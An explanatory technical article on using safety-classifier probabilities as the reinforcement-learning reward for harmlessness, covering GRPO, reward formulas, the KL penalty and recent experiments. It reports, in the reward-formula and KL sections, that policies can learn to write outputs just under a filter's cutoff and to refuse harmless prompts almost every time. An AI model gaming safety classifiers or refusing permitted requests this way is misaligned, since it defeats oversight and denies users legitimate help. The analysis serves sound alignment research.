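# Training language models for harmlessness with safety-classifier scores as the only reward, and whether a learned reward model is needed

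## Safety classifiers, reward models and the training loop they drive

Developers usually finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. A scorer gives each response a number, called the reward, and an update to the policy makes higher-scoring responses more likely. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second language model that developers have trained on comparisons that each record the better of two responses.

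Many companies that run chatbots already screen the output with a safety classifier, or guard model, trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe. It returns a probability *p* that a response is unsafe. A developer training a model for harmlessness can use that probability directly as the reward, so that a lower *p* gives a higher reward. Researchers don't yet know whether a policy trained this way becomes harmless and stays useful, or whether the training still needs a preference-trained reward model. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it comes from small models.

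Whether a learned reward model is needed matters in practice because building one is expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a helpfulness reward model built from 66,000 response pairs for the reasoning model of the same name. An earlier DeepSeek model judged every pair four times, so the pairs kept after filtering required at least 264,000 model calls. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, whose base model has 671 billion parameters. Human comparisons cost more per item, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used about 95,000 response pairs over three rounds of annotation and training.

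Guard models are free to download. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Hosted safety judges are cheap too. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) paid 0.14 US dollars to rescore 4,324 test items with Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities. At that price, scoring all 76,800 responses from one of their training runs would cost a few dollars.

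### One step of training

Lee and colleagues ran the loop at a typical research scale, training a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters for 300 steps. At each step, the policy generates 8 responses to each of 32 new prompts, and the scorer assigns each response a number based on the prompt and the response. The algorithm turns the 256 numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse than expected each response did. It then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The training uses no reference answers. The policy learns only from differences in score among its own responses, so the scorer cannot reinforce a behaviour that the policy never samples.

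Most of the recent safety work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes the advantage from the group of responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantages are roughly +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The update weights each advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to limit how much a single batch can change the policy. The objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

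Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO, typically computes advantages using a learned value model that predicts the remaining reward from each point in the response. This model is usually about as large as the policy. PPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts the penalty in the loss.

Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the GRPO advantages. If all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward contributes no gradient on that prompt. If four earn 0.999 and four earn 0.998, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been one and zero. A guard model that scores most responses very close to zero or one will produce many groups of both kinds.

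### Reading a probability from a guard model

Most current guard models are language models that answer a classification question in words. The guard receives instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and its next word is a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it emits that word it has already assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the score comes from there. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes the probabilities of the two label tokens and rescales them to sum to one. In terms of the unsafe label:

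$$p = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $z$ is a token's raw score (its logit) and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. If the guard gives probability 0.06 to "unsafe", 0.90 to "safe" and 0.04 to other words, then $p = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.90) = 0.0625$. *ThinkSafe* uses the complement, $1 - p$, as the reward, which is the probability of "safe" with other words excluded.

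Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the deployer's rules. Anyone who wants a single score from it has to decide whether to count that label as safe or unsafe. It also reports whether a response is a refusal, which is useful in training. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) takes two rewards from Qwen3Guard, one for safety and one for answering sensitive prompts instead of refusing them. Jev works from a fixed yes/no question. Lee and colleagues ask it whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm and, in a separate request, whether the response declines.

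### Fitting a reward model to pairs

A reward model assigns a single number $R(y, x)$ to a response $y$ given a prompt $x$, but its training data contain no such numbers. They contain pairs, with the preferred response marked $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the two by assuming that the chance of one response beating the other depends only on the difference between their scores:

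$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(y_w, x) - R(y_l, x)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(R(y_w, x) - R(y_l, x))$ over the pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Equal scores imply that both responses are equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of 2 implies that the higher-scoring response is preferred about 88 per cent of the time.

Both formulas apply the logistic function to a difference. The guard model compares two labels for one response, while the reward model compares two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward model's scores for every response to a given prompt does not change its loss, so the scores have no natural zero and no value of $R$ means "harmful". They also have no upper limit, whereas *p* stays between zero and one and has an obvious cutoff at 0.5.

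Neither format is better in general. If a model gives eight responses to a request for bomb-making instructions and all of them comply, a sound guard gives each a *p* near one. Those scores are correct, but they barely differ, so they are nearly useless as a training signal. A reward model can rank the eight, perhaps by how much usable detail they contain, but the ranking doesn't show that even the best of them is dangerous. If all eight responses are refusals, the guard passes them all, and only the reward model has been trained on anything that could separate a curt refusal from one that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

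GRPO narrows the gap somewhat because it discards the absolute level of the guard's scores and keeps only the differences within a group. Scale matters again when a developer adds two scores. In the main experiment of *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), the reward is the sum of an unbounded reward model score and a term from Meta's Llama Guard 2 that cannot exceed 0.5.

### A guard model is learned too

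A guard model is a neural network fitted to data, and it makes errors, so the phrase "without a reward model", which often appears in papers on this subject, can mislead. The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard by supervised fine-tuning on more than 1.19 million samples, some human-annotated and others synthetic. To label the unlabelled material, the team combined votes from several Qwen models, and the resulting labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 against a human-labelled validation set. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged.) Models with safety training seldom write harmful text, so the team generated unsafe responses with base models that had not had this training.

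The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard classifies responses well but far from perfectly. Its F1 averages 83.7 per cent across seven English benchmarks, even with the better of its two modes (counting controversial responses as unsafe or as safe) chosen for each benchmark. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples moved borderline items across the line between safe and unsafe. The guard's score is therefore absolute in form, but its cutoff reflects its developers' policy and how they sampled the training data.

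A safety classifier is itself a learned model, so training without a reward model still relies on learned judgment. Dropping the reward model removes a scorer trained on preferences and the cost of collecting them. The question is whether training needs such a scorer in addition to the classifier. A developer who uses an existing classifier does save money, though someone else has paid for the labels it was trained on.

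### Scorers that mix the two

Several well-known systems sit on the border between guard and reward model, and they make the contrast less tidy than the formulas suggest. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* learns from both kinds of data. Crowdworkers first labelled each question-and-answer pair, and a pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating each criterion on its own. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels together trained a cost model $C$, with the loss

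$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

In this loss, $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining a response exactly on the border of safety, with a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe then amounts to comparing it with the imaginary response and judging it more harmful. Without the comparison term, the loss is the usual one for a two-class classifier, with $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that a response is unsafe. A guard model can therefore be seen as a cost model trained only on comparisons with the borderline response.

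The comparisons rank responses with the same label by severity, and the labels set the zero point of the cost scale. Dai and colleagues needed that zero point because their training maximises the helpfulness reward subject to a limit on the average cost. A multiplier on the cost term grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once it complies. An ordinary reward model has no fixed point at which to set such a limit.

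DeepSeek-R1's safety reward model may effectively be a guard model. The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* describes a dataset of 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and contrasts this "point-wise" training with the pairwise loss used for the helpfulness model. However, the data section of the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes both reward models as learning from "ranked responses". The same sentence appears in the appendix of the earlier version. The point-wise account is more likely to be right because it gives the dataset's size and names the training method, while the other is a passing remark, but the published documents do not settle the matter.

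DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a safety set or a helpfulness set. Each response received only its set's score, plus rewards for format and for keeping to one language. If the point-wise account holds, a large production pipeline therefore trained on little more than a classifier's score for safety prompts. But the same stage also used a preference-trained reward model for the helpfulness prompts, and the documents don't show how the policy would have turned out without it.

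The distinction between safety classifiers and reward models continues to blur. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a safety reward model that learns to distinguish borderline violations from severe ones and lets developers change its standards without retraining. It is designed for use in the reinforcement learning loop, where a graded score is more useful than a safe-or-unsafe label.

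### Earlier uses of classifiers as rewards

Language models were already being rewarded with a classifier's output in 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al.) used a sentiment classifier trained on reviews as a stand-in for human labellers. The experiment tested whether reinforcement learning could optimise such a score. It could, but as the policy moved further from its starting point, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

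The same paper may be the first to compare the two kinds of scorer. Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies on a small amount of data about human preferences for sentiment, and people preferred the resulting text to text from policies that had optimised the classifier. This is early evidence for preference training, but it is weak evidence when the goal is safety, because a classifier of review sentiment is a poor proxy for what people enjoy in a story continuation, while a guard model has at least been trained on the property the developer wants.

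*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later used both a classifier and a reward model in its sentiment experiment. The researchers sampled 4 completions for each of 25,000 text openings, ranked them with a classifier that served as the ground truth, and fitted a reward model to the resulting 150,000 pairs. The extra step made sense as a way to simulate human preferences, but it would make little sense in a real safety pipeline, because a reward model trained on a classifier's rankings can at best recover what the classifier already supplies.

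Researchers turned to toxicity after sentiment. Ball and Haupt describe methods from 2020 and 2021, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, that used small classifiers or auxiliary language models to steer a model away from toxic text as it generated. These methods didn't change the generator's weights, so they avoided retraining it but added computation to every response.

Harmlessness training used preference comparisons instead. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Later that year, their Constitutional AI work replaced part of the human feedback with judgments from a language model that followed a written set of principles. This removed many of the human labellers but kept the preference pipeline, whereas guard-only training also removes the comparisons.

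### What the experiments measure

The experiments use four kinds of measurement, none of which is very informative alone. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful response, so a policy that refuses everything would score a perfect zero. Lee and colleagues measure it on 300 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, graded by the benchmark's own classifier. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.287, or about 86 of the 300.

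Measuring over-refusal, the share of safe prompts that the model declines, exposes that policy. The tests usually use safe prompts that look alarming. Lee and colleagues use the 250 safe prompts of XSTest and the 1,319 of OR-Bench-Hard, and classify responses as refusals with Qwen3Guard. Because a model can refuse rarely and still answer badly, they also compute a pairwise win rate. An LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade) compares the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. The judge sees each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the answer in first place. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change in quality.

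Ball and Haupt use judge scores instead. GPT-4.1 gives each response one score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. They grade the policy and its filter as one system, and any response the filter blocks gets the best harmlessness score and the worst helpfulness score. A policy can therefore gain helpfulness on their scale just by triggering the filter less often, so their figures can't be compared with a win rate measured on the policy alone.

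Most of the graders used to measure harm are themselves language models or safety classifiers. If a grader misses the same harmful responses as the classifier that supplied the reward, measured harm can fall while some of the real harm remains.

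## How a classifier's probability is turned into a reward

Developers can use several formulas to turn a guard model's probability *p* into a reward. The formulas differ in how much the reward changes when *p* changes slightly, and one of them gives clearly harmful text the same reward as clearly harmless text.

### Four formulas

This table gives the reward under each formula at four values of *p*, using natural logarithms.

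| *p* | 1 − *p* | log(1 − *p*) | 0/1, cut at 0.5 | Distance of *p* from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 | 0.49 |

The simplest reward is 1 − *p*, which Lee and colleagues use for harmful prompts in their main runs. A fall of 0.1 in *p* raises the reward by 0.1 whatever the starting value, so the policy gains reward both for making a dangerous answer slightly less dangerous and for making a safe answer look slightly safer.

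The logarithm log(1 − *p*) ranks responses in the same order as 1 − *p* but puts larger gaps between the rewards of unsafe responses. Lowering *p* from 0.99 to 0.90 adds about 2.3 to this reward, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 adds about 0.1. Under 1 − *p*, both changes add 0.09. Suppose four responses to one prompt have *p* of 0.999, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. With 1 − *p*, GRPO gives the two worst responses almost equal advantages, −0.92 and −0.89. With the logarithm they get −1.36 and −0.55, so the update penalizes the worst response much more than the second worst.

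That contrast could help on prompts where nearly everything the policy writes is harmful, but it relies on the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, which may be little more than noise in the guard. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so a developer has to cap *p* just below one to avoid an infinite penalty. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ball and Haupt trained a policy on this form, so their experiments don't show whether it works.

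A binary reward is 1 when *p* is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a response at 0.49 gets the same reward as one at 0.01. Ball and Haupt warn that training a model to avoid its filter encourages outputs just on the safe side of the cutoff, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Their warning applies more to the binary reward than to 1 − *p*, which is still 0.48 higher for a response at 0.01 than for one at 0.49.

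### The margin reward and the filter behind it

Ball and Haupt propose the margin reward, |*p* − 0.5|. It is lowest at the 0.5 cutoff and rises as *p* moves toward 0 or 1, so it encourages text that the guard classifies confidently, whether as safe or unsafe.

Ball and Haupt's argument assumes that a filter screens every response before the user sees it. Let $U_{\text{show}}(p)$ be the average value of showing a response with unsafe probability *p*, and $U_{\text{block}}(p)$ the average value of replacing it with a refusal. They assume that as *p* rises, showing never becomes more valuable and blocking never becomes less valuable. They also assume the developer sets the cutoff τ optimally, where the two values are equal. Below τ, the system shows the response, and showing it is worth at least $U_{\text{show}}(\tau)$. Above τ, the system blocks the response, and blocking it is worth at least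 $U_{\text{block}}(\tau)$, which is the same amount. The system's value is therefore lowest at the cutoff and never falls as *p* moves away from it.

The margin reward gives 0.49 both to a clearly harmful response that is blocked and to a clearly safe one that reaches the user. The theorem does not imply that these are equally good, because it only compares responses on the same side of the cutoff. In Ball and Haupt's main experiment, the reward also includes a reward model's score, which can favour the useful answer, but the guard-only version omits this score. The theorem also assumes that the share of truly unsafe responses rises with *p*. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase any type of harm on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

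Without a filter, the margin reward can reinforce the most harmful response as much as the safest. For example, if four responses to a harmful request have *p* of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Judged harm still fell in all four models that Ball and Haupt trained on the margin alone, but they measured it with the filter in place.

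They also tried a version that takes the direction from the prompt. With *q* as the probability that the prompt is unsafe, the reward is

$$r = \text{sgn}(q - 0.5)\,(p - 0.5)$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. On harmless prompts, this rewards a low *p*. On harmful prompts it rewards a *high* one, on the theory that a filter can easily catch blatantly harmful text. Judged harm rose in three of the four models, partly because the policies refused less and the filter missed some of what they wrote instead.

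### Harmless prompts need a different reward

None of these formulas gives a policy much more reward for answering a harmless question well than for refusing it, because both responses are safe and an accurate guard gives both a *p* near zero. On harmful prompts, refusing reliably earns a high reward. A policy trained on both kinds of prompt with 1 − *p* alone can therefore learn to refuse every prompt while losing almost no reward.

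Lee and colleagues deal with this by changing the question. Their training set labels each prompt as harmful or not, and the reward depends on the label:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ 1 - p_{\text{ref}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the response refuses. Their wording of the question also counts as a refusal any response that deflects, lectures instead of answering, or answers only a sanitised version of the request.

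This is still a guard-only reward, since both probabilities come from a safety judge, but it depends on correct prompt labels. If the data label a harmful request as harmless, the second line rewards the policy for complying. The refusal term also rewards any answer regardless of quality, and the quality of everyday answers fell in most of Lee and colleagues' runs that relied on it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, offer some evidence that it helps to reward harmful and harmless prompts differently. They score responses for safety, utility and honesty with an existing reward model, ArmoRM. Harmful prompts get the safety score alone, and harmless prompts get the lower of the safety score and the average of all three, so a safe but useless refusal can't score well. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, the full method refused 1.2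 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 7.8 per cent without the separate rewards. The gain may be smaller with a guard's refusal probability, which is a cruder signal than ArmoRM's utility score.

### A group of eight

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it removes much of the difference between one formula and another.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a harmful prompt, and a binary reward gives seven of them 1 and the other 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each safe response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.331 = +0.378, and the unsafe one gets (0 − 0.875)/0.331 = −2.646. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Software that uses the sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, would give +0.354 and −2.475.)

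Now suppose the reward is 1 − *p* and all eight responses are safe, but the guard assigns one of them a slightly higher *p*. Seven responses get a reward of 0.99 and one gets 0.97, so the mean is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066. The advantages are again +0.378 and −2.646. The gap in reward is fifty times smaller than before, but the update penalizes a harmless response as strongly as it penalized the harmful one.

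Normalisation keeps the relative spacing when a group contains more than two values. If six responses score 0.99, one scores 0.97 and one scores 0.01, the response at 0.97 gets +0.32 after normalisation. Training can therefore strongly discourage a response in one group and encourage the same response, with the same score, in another, depending on the other responses in the group.

Eight equal rewards give no signal, whether the responses are all safe or all harmful. Chen and colleagues work out how often a 0/1 reward escapes this. If each of *G* responses is independently safe with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

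$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - s^G - (1 - s)^G$$

If each response is safe with probability *s*, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is 99 per cent at *s* = 0.5, 57 per cent at 0.9 and under 8 per cent at 0.99. The signal therefore fades as training succeeds, which is harmless, but it is equally weak at *s* = 0.01, where the policy most needs correcting. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with 0/1 safety rewards, every response was unsafe in half of the groups of eight.

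Training libraries offer some control over these effects. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL library that Lee and colleagues used, describes a setting that turns off division by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be +0.125 and −0.875 for the binary group, and +0.0025 and −0.0175 for the group of safe responses. Another setting divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so larger differences in reward still produce larger differences in advantage. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* documents an optional threshold that skips any group whose rewards barely vary. A threshold of 0.01 would skip the group of safe responses.

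NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes dynamic sampling, which keeps only prompts whose responses get different rewards. This stops uninformative prompts from filling the batch, but the policy still learns nothing about a prompt on which every response is harmful. Chen and colleagues also train the policy directly on a ready-made safe response to each harmful prompt. In their ablation, this step raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24 to 50 per cent. It also means the guard or reward model is no longer the only source of the training signal.

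### The design of *Jev-as-a-Reward*

*Jev-as-a-Reward*, by Lee and colleagues, compares a probability reward with a binary reward from the same judge. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a pool of 12,000 prompts. Harmful requests from the WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets made up 40 per cent of the pool. Another 30 per cent were borderline prompts, which look alarming but are safe to answer, and 30 per cent were general instructions. The researchers removed every prompt that overlapped with the test sets.

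Each run lasts 300 steps and uses each prompt at most once. It trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, and takes about six hours on a single H200 GPU. Lee and colleagues ran every main condition with two random seeds, which also determine the order of the prompts. They tested six reward conditions.

| Condition | Harmful prompts | Borderline and general prompts |
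|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − *p* from Jev | 1 − *p*ref from Jev |
| Binary | 1 if Jev's *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 − *p*ref from Jev |
| Delegation | 1 − *p* where Jev is confident, otherwise a 0/1 verdict from GPT-4o-mini | 1 − *p*ref from Jev |
| Verdict only | 0/1 verdict from GPT-4o-mini | 1 − *p*ref from Jev |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1 − *p* from Jev | a helpfulness score from Jev, minus *p*ref |
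| WildGuard | 1 − *p* from WildGuard | 1 − *p*ref from WildGuard |

Jev counts as confident when the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* is at least 0.93. WildGuard is an open guard model with 7 billion parameters. The binary and WildGuard conditions ran only on Llama. The Qwen runs used a newer version of Jev than the Llama runs, so comparisons between Llama and Qwen also involve a different judge.

### Probability against a binary reward

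At the start of training, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench was 0.287, or 86 harmful responses to 300 requests. After 300 steps with the probability reward, the rate had fallen to 0.040 (12 responses) in one seed and 0.153 (46) in the other. With the binary reward, it had fallen to 0.163 (49) and 0.167 (50).

Both rewards made Llama safer. The probability reward did clearly better at the final checkpoint, but that result comes from one seed. The earlier checkpoints provide further evidence in its favor.

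| Reward on Llama | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 42 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Probability, seed 43 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.153 |
| Binary, seed 42 | 0.307 | 0.230 | 0.163 |
| Binary, seed 43 | 0.183 | 0.070 | 0.167 |

When runs are matched by seed, the probability reward has a lower attack success rate than the binary reward at all six checkpoints. Three checkpoints come from each pair of runs, so the six results are not independent, but they make it less likely that the difference is due to a lucky final step. The probability reward also did better on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark of 313 harmful prompts. Llama's harm score fell from 0.018 to 0.009 and 0.013 in the two runs with the probability reward, and rose to 0.021 and 0.022 in the two with the binary reward. The binary reward also increased the amount of harm that Jev confidently scored as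 safe.

Results vary enough within a run to reverse many comparisons. In seed 43, the policy trained on the classifier's probability went from 4 harmful responses at step 200 to 46 at step 300. One verdict-only run on Llama had an attack success rate of 0.730 at step 100, far worse than the untrained model, and 0.017 at step 200. Lee and colleagues note that checkpoints from one run often differ more than the conditions do at a single checkpoint, and they recommend evaluating several checkpoints. Two seeds are too few to reliably estimate the difference between the rewards.

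The verdict-only runs are also mixed evidence that 0/1 rewards are the problem. On Qwen, which started at an attack success rate of 0.240, they ended at 0.170 and 0.197, much worse than the 0.053 and 0.047 reached with the probability reward. On Llama, they ended at 0.060 and 0.077, better on average than the probability reward. The two rewards came from different judges, GPT-4o-mini and Jev, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward's form, but the Llama runs show that training with a 0/1 reward can end with a low attack success rate.

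### How much signal each reward provides

Lee and colleagues also counted the groups that gave the policy no signal because all eight rewards were identical. On Llama, these made up 92 per cent of harmful-prompt groups with the binary reward, 87 to 88 per cent with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, and 70 to 75 per cent with the classifier's probability. A batch of 32 prompts contains about 13 harmful ones, so the binary reward provided roughly one informative harmful prompt per step, while the probability provided three or four.

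So many exact ties are surprising for a probability. Jev may round its output, but WildGuard produced a similar share of ties, 72 to 74 per cent, and Lee and colleagues computed WildGuard's probability from its token probabilities. A more likely cause is that Llama often writes the same stock refusal eight times, and a deterministic scorer gives identical responses the same score. On Qwen, 40 per cent of groups tied under the probability reward, compared with 85 to 86 per cent under GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

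The 92 per cent figure also shows the limits of the formula for mixed groups, which assumes that every harmful prompt carries the same risk. Under that assumption, 92 per cent of groups would tie if Jev flagged only about 1 per cent of responses. Yet Qwen3Guard labelled 12 to 20 per cent of the responses in these runs unsafe, depending on the seed and the stage of training. Either the harmful responses cluster on a few prompts, or Jev passes much of what Qwen3Guard flags, or both.

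Lee and colleagues also call the signal in the remaining binary groups "oversized". They report that, early in training on Llama, rewards within a group with any signal had a standard deviation before normalisation of about 0.41 under the binary condition and only 0.06 under the probability. According to the paper's appendix, training used group-normalised rewards, TRL's default, so in such groups GRPO divided the binary rewards by about 0.41 and the probability rewards by about 0.06.

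After that division, the typical size of an advantage is the same in both. For any group whose rewards vary,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = 1$$

and no response in a group of eight can have an advantage beyond ±2.646, whichever formula produced the rewards. The binary signal would be about seven times larger only if Lee and colleagues had turned the scaling off. With scaling on, "oversized" is a better description of the probability reward, under which a gap of 0.02 can produce a full-sized update.

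This objection doesn't apply to the difference in the number of informative groups, which is the more plausible reason for the probability's advantage. It can't be the whole explanation, because the verdict-only runs on Llama had almost as few informative groups as the binary runs but ended with lower attack success rates. Some of the extra informative groups under the probability reward must reflect tiny differences in the guard's confidence, which may teach the policy little about harm. A reward with three or five levels would help separate these effects by breaking some ties while ignoring the smallest gaps, but Lee and colleagues tested only the two extremes.

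## What the KL penalty does when the reward is a safety score

When a safety classifier's score is the only reward, the policy gets no reward for accuracy, tone or useful detail. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that helps preserve those qualities, and how well it does so depends largely on its coefficient, β.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model:

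$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A response that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, each time it appears.

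The best possible policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substituting that into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

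The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The argument applies when the reward for a given response stays fixed while the policy changes.

It is easier to see what this means for two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

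If the guard gives two responses the same score, the exponential in their probability ratio is one, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio they had under the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a cooking question well nine times out of ten and badly once, and the guard gives all ten answers the same score. The optimal policy then also answers well nine times out of ten. The model can therefore stay helpful even though training never rewards helpfulness, which is the best theoretical argument for doing without a learned reward model.

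Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. For one of the guard rewards this has a very concrete meaning. With $r = \log(1-p)$ and β = 1, the exponential is just $1-p$, the guard's probability that the response is safe, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,(1-p)}{Z(x)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, \text{safe})$$

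A developer could get the same distribution without training, by sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with probability $1-p$. Here $Z$ is the overall probability that the reference model's response is safe, and the optimum's divergence from the reference model is at most $-\log Z$. This bound is only 6.9 nats even for a prompt that the reference model answers harmfully 999 times in 1,000.

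Korbak and colleagues also warn that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, no matter how rarely the reference model would have written them.

### A benign question at three values of β

Guards almost never give exactly equal scores. Take a harmless question to which the reference model gives a helpful answer 70 per cent of the time, a hedged answer 20 per cent of the time and a refusal 10 per cent of the time. The guard considers all three safe but is slightly more confident about the refusal. With the reward 1 − *p*, the optimal shares are:

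| | Helpful answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, 1 − *p* | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reference share | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Optimum at β = 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

At β = 0.1 the policy barely changes. At β = 0.001 it refuses a harmless question almost every time, although this raises its average reward only from 0.984 to 1. A policy that always refuses has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.001 the penalty for this is 0.0023, much less than the 0.016 gain in reward.

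A score gap equal to β multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7, so β effectively sets how large a gap must be to change the policy much. At β = 0.1, the odds of a clearly harmful response (*p* = 0.99) against a safe one (*p* = 0.01) fall by a factor of about 18,000, while the gap of 0.02 in the example changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2. In theory, a β near 0.1 would therefore remove most of the harm the guard can detect and leave harmless answers nearly unchanged, but published safety runs often use 0.001.

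### GRPO makes the penalty weaker than it looks

These calculations use the raw reward, but standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, σ, and leaves the KL term unchanged. This changes the balance between the two terms in the same way as multiplying β by σ. Given the standard deviations that Lee and colleagues report for early training on Llama, a nominal β of 0.001 acted more like 0.00006 with the probability reward and 0.0004 with the binary reward.

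For the benign question, the three scores, weighted by their reference shares, have a standard deviation of about 0.0066. Dividing by it makes a nominal β of 0.1 act like 0.00066, and the optimum is again near-total refusal. The protection in the table's third row therefore depends on leaving the division out. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) leave it out when they train models for safety with GRPO.

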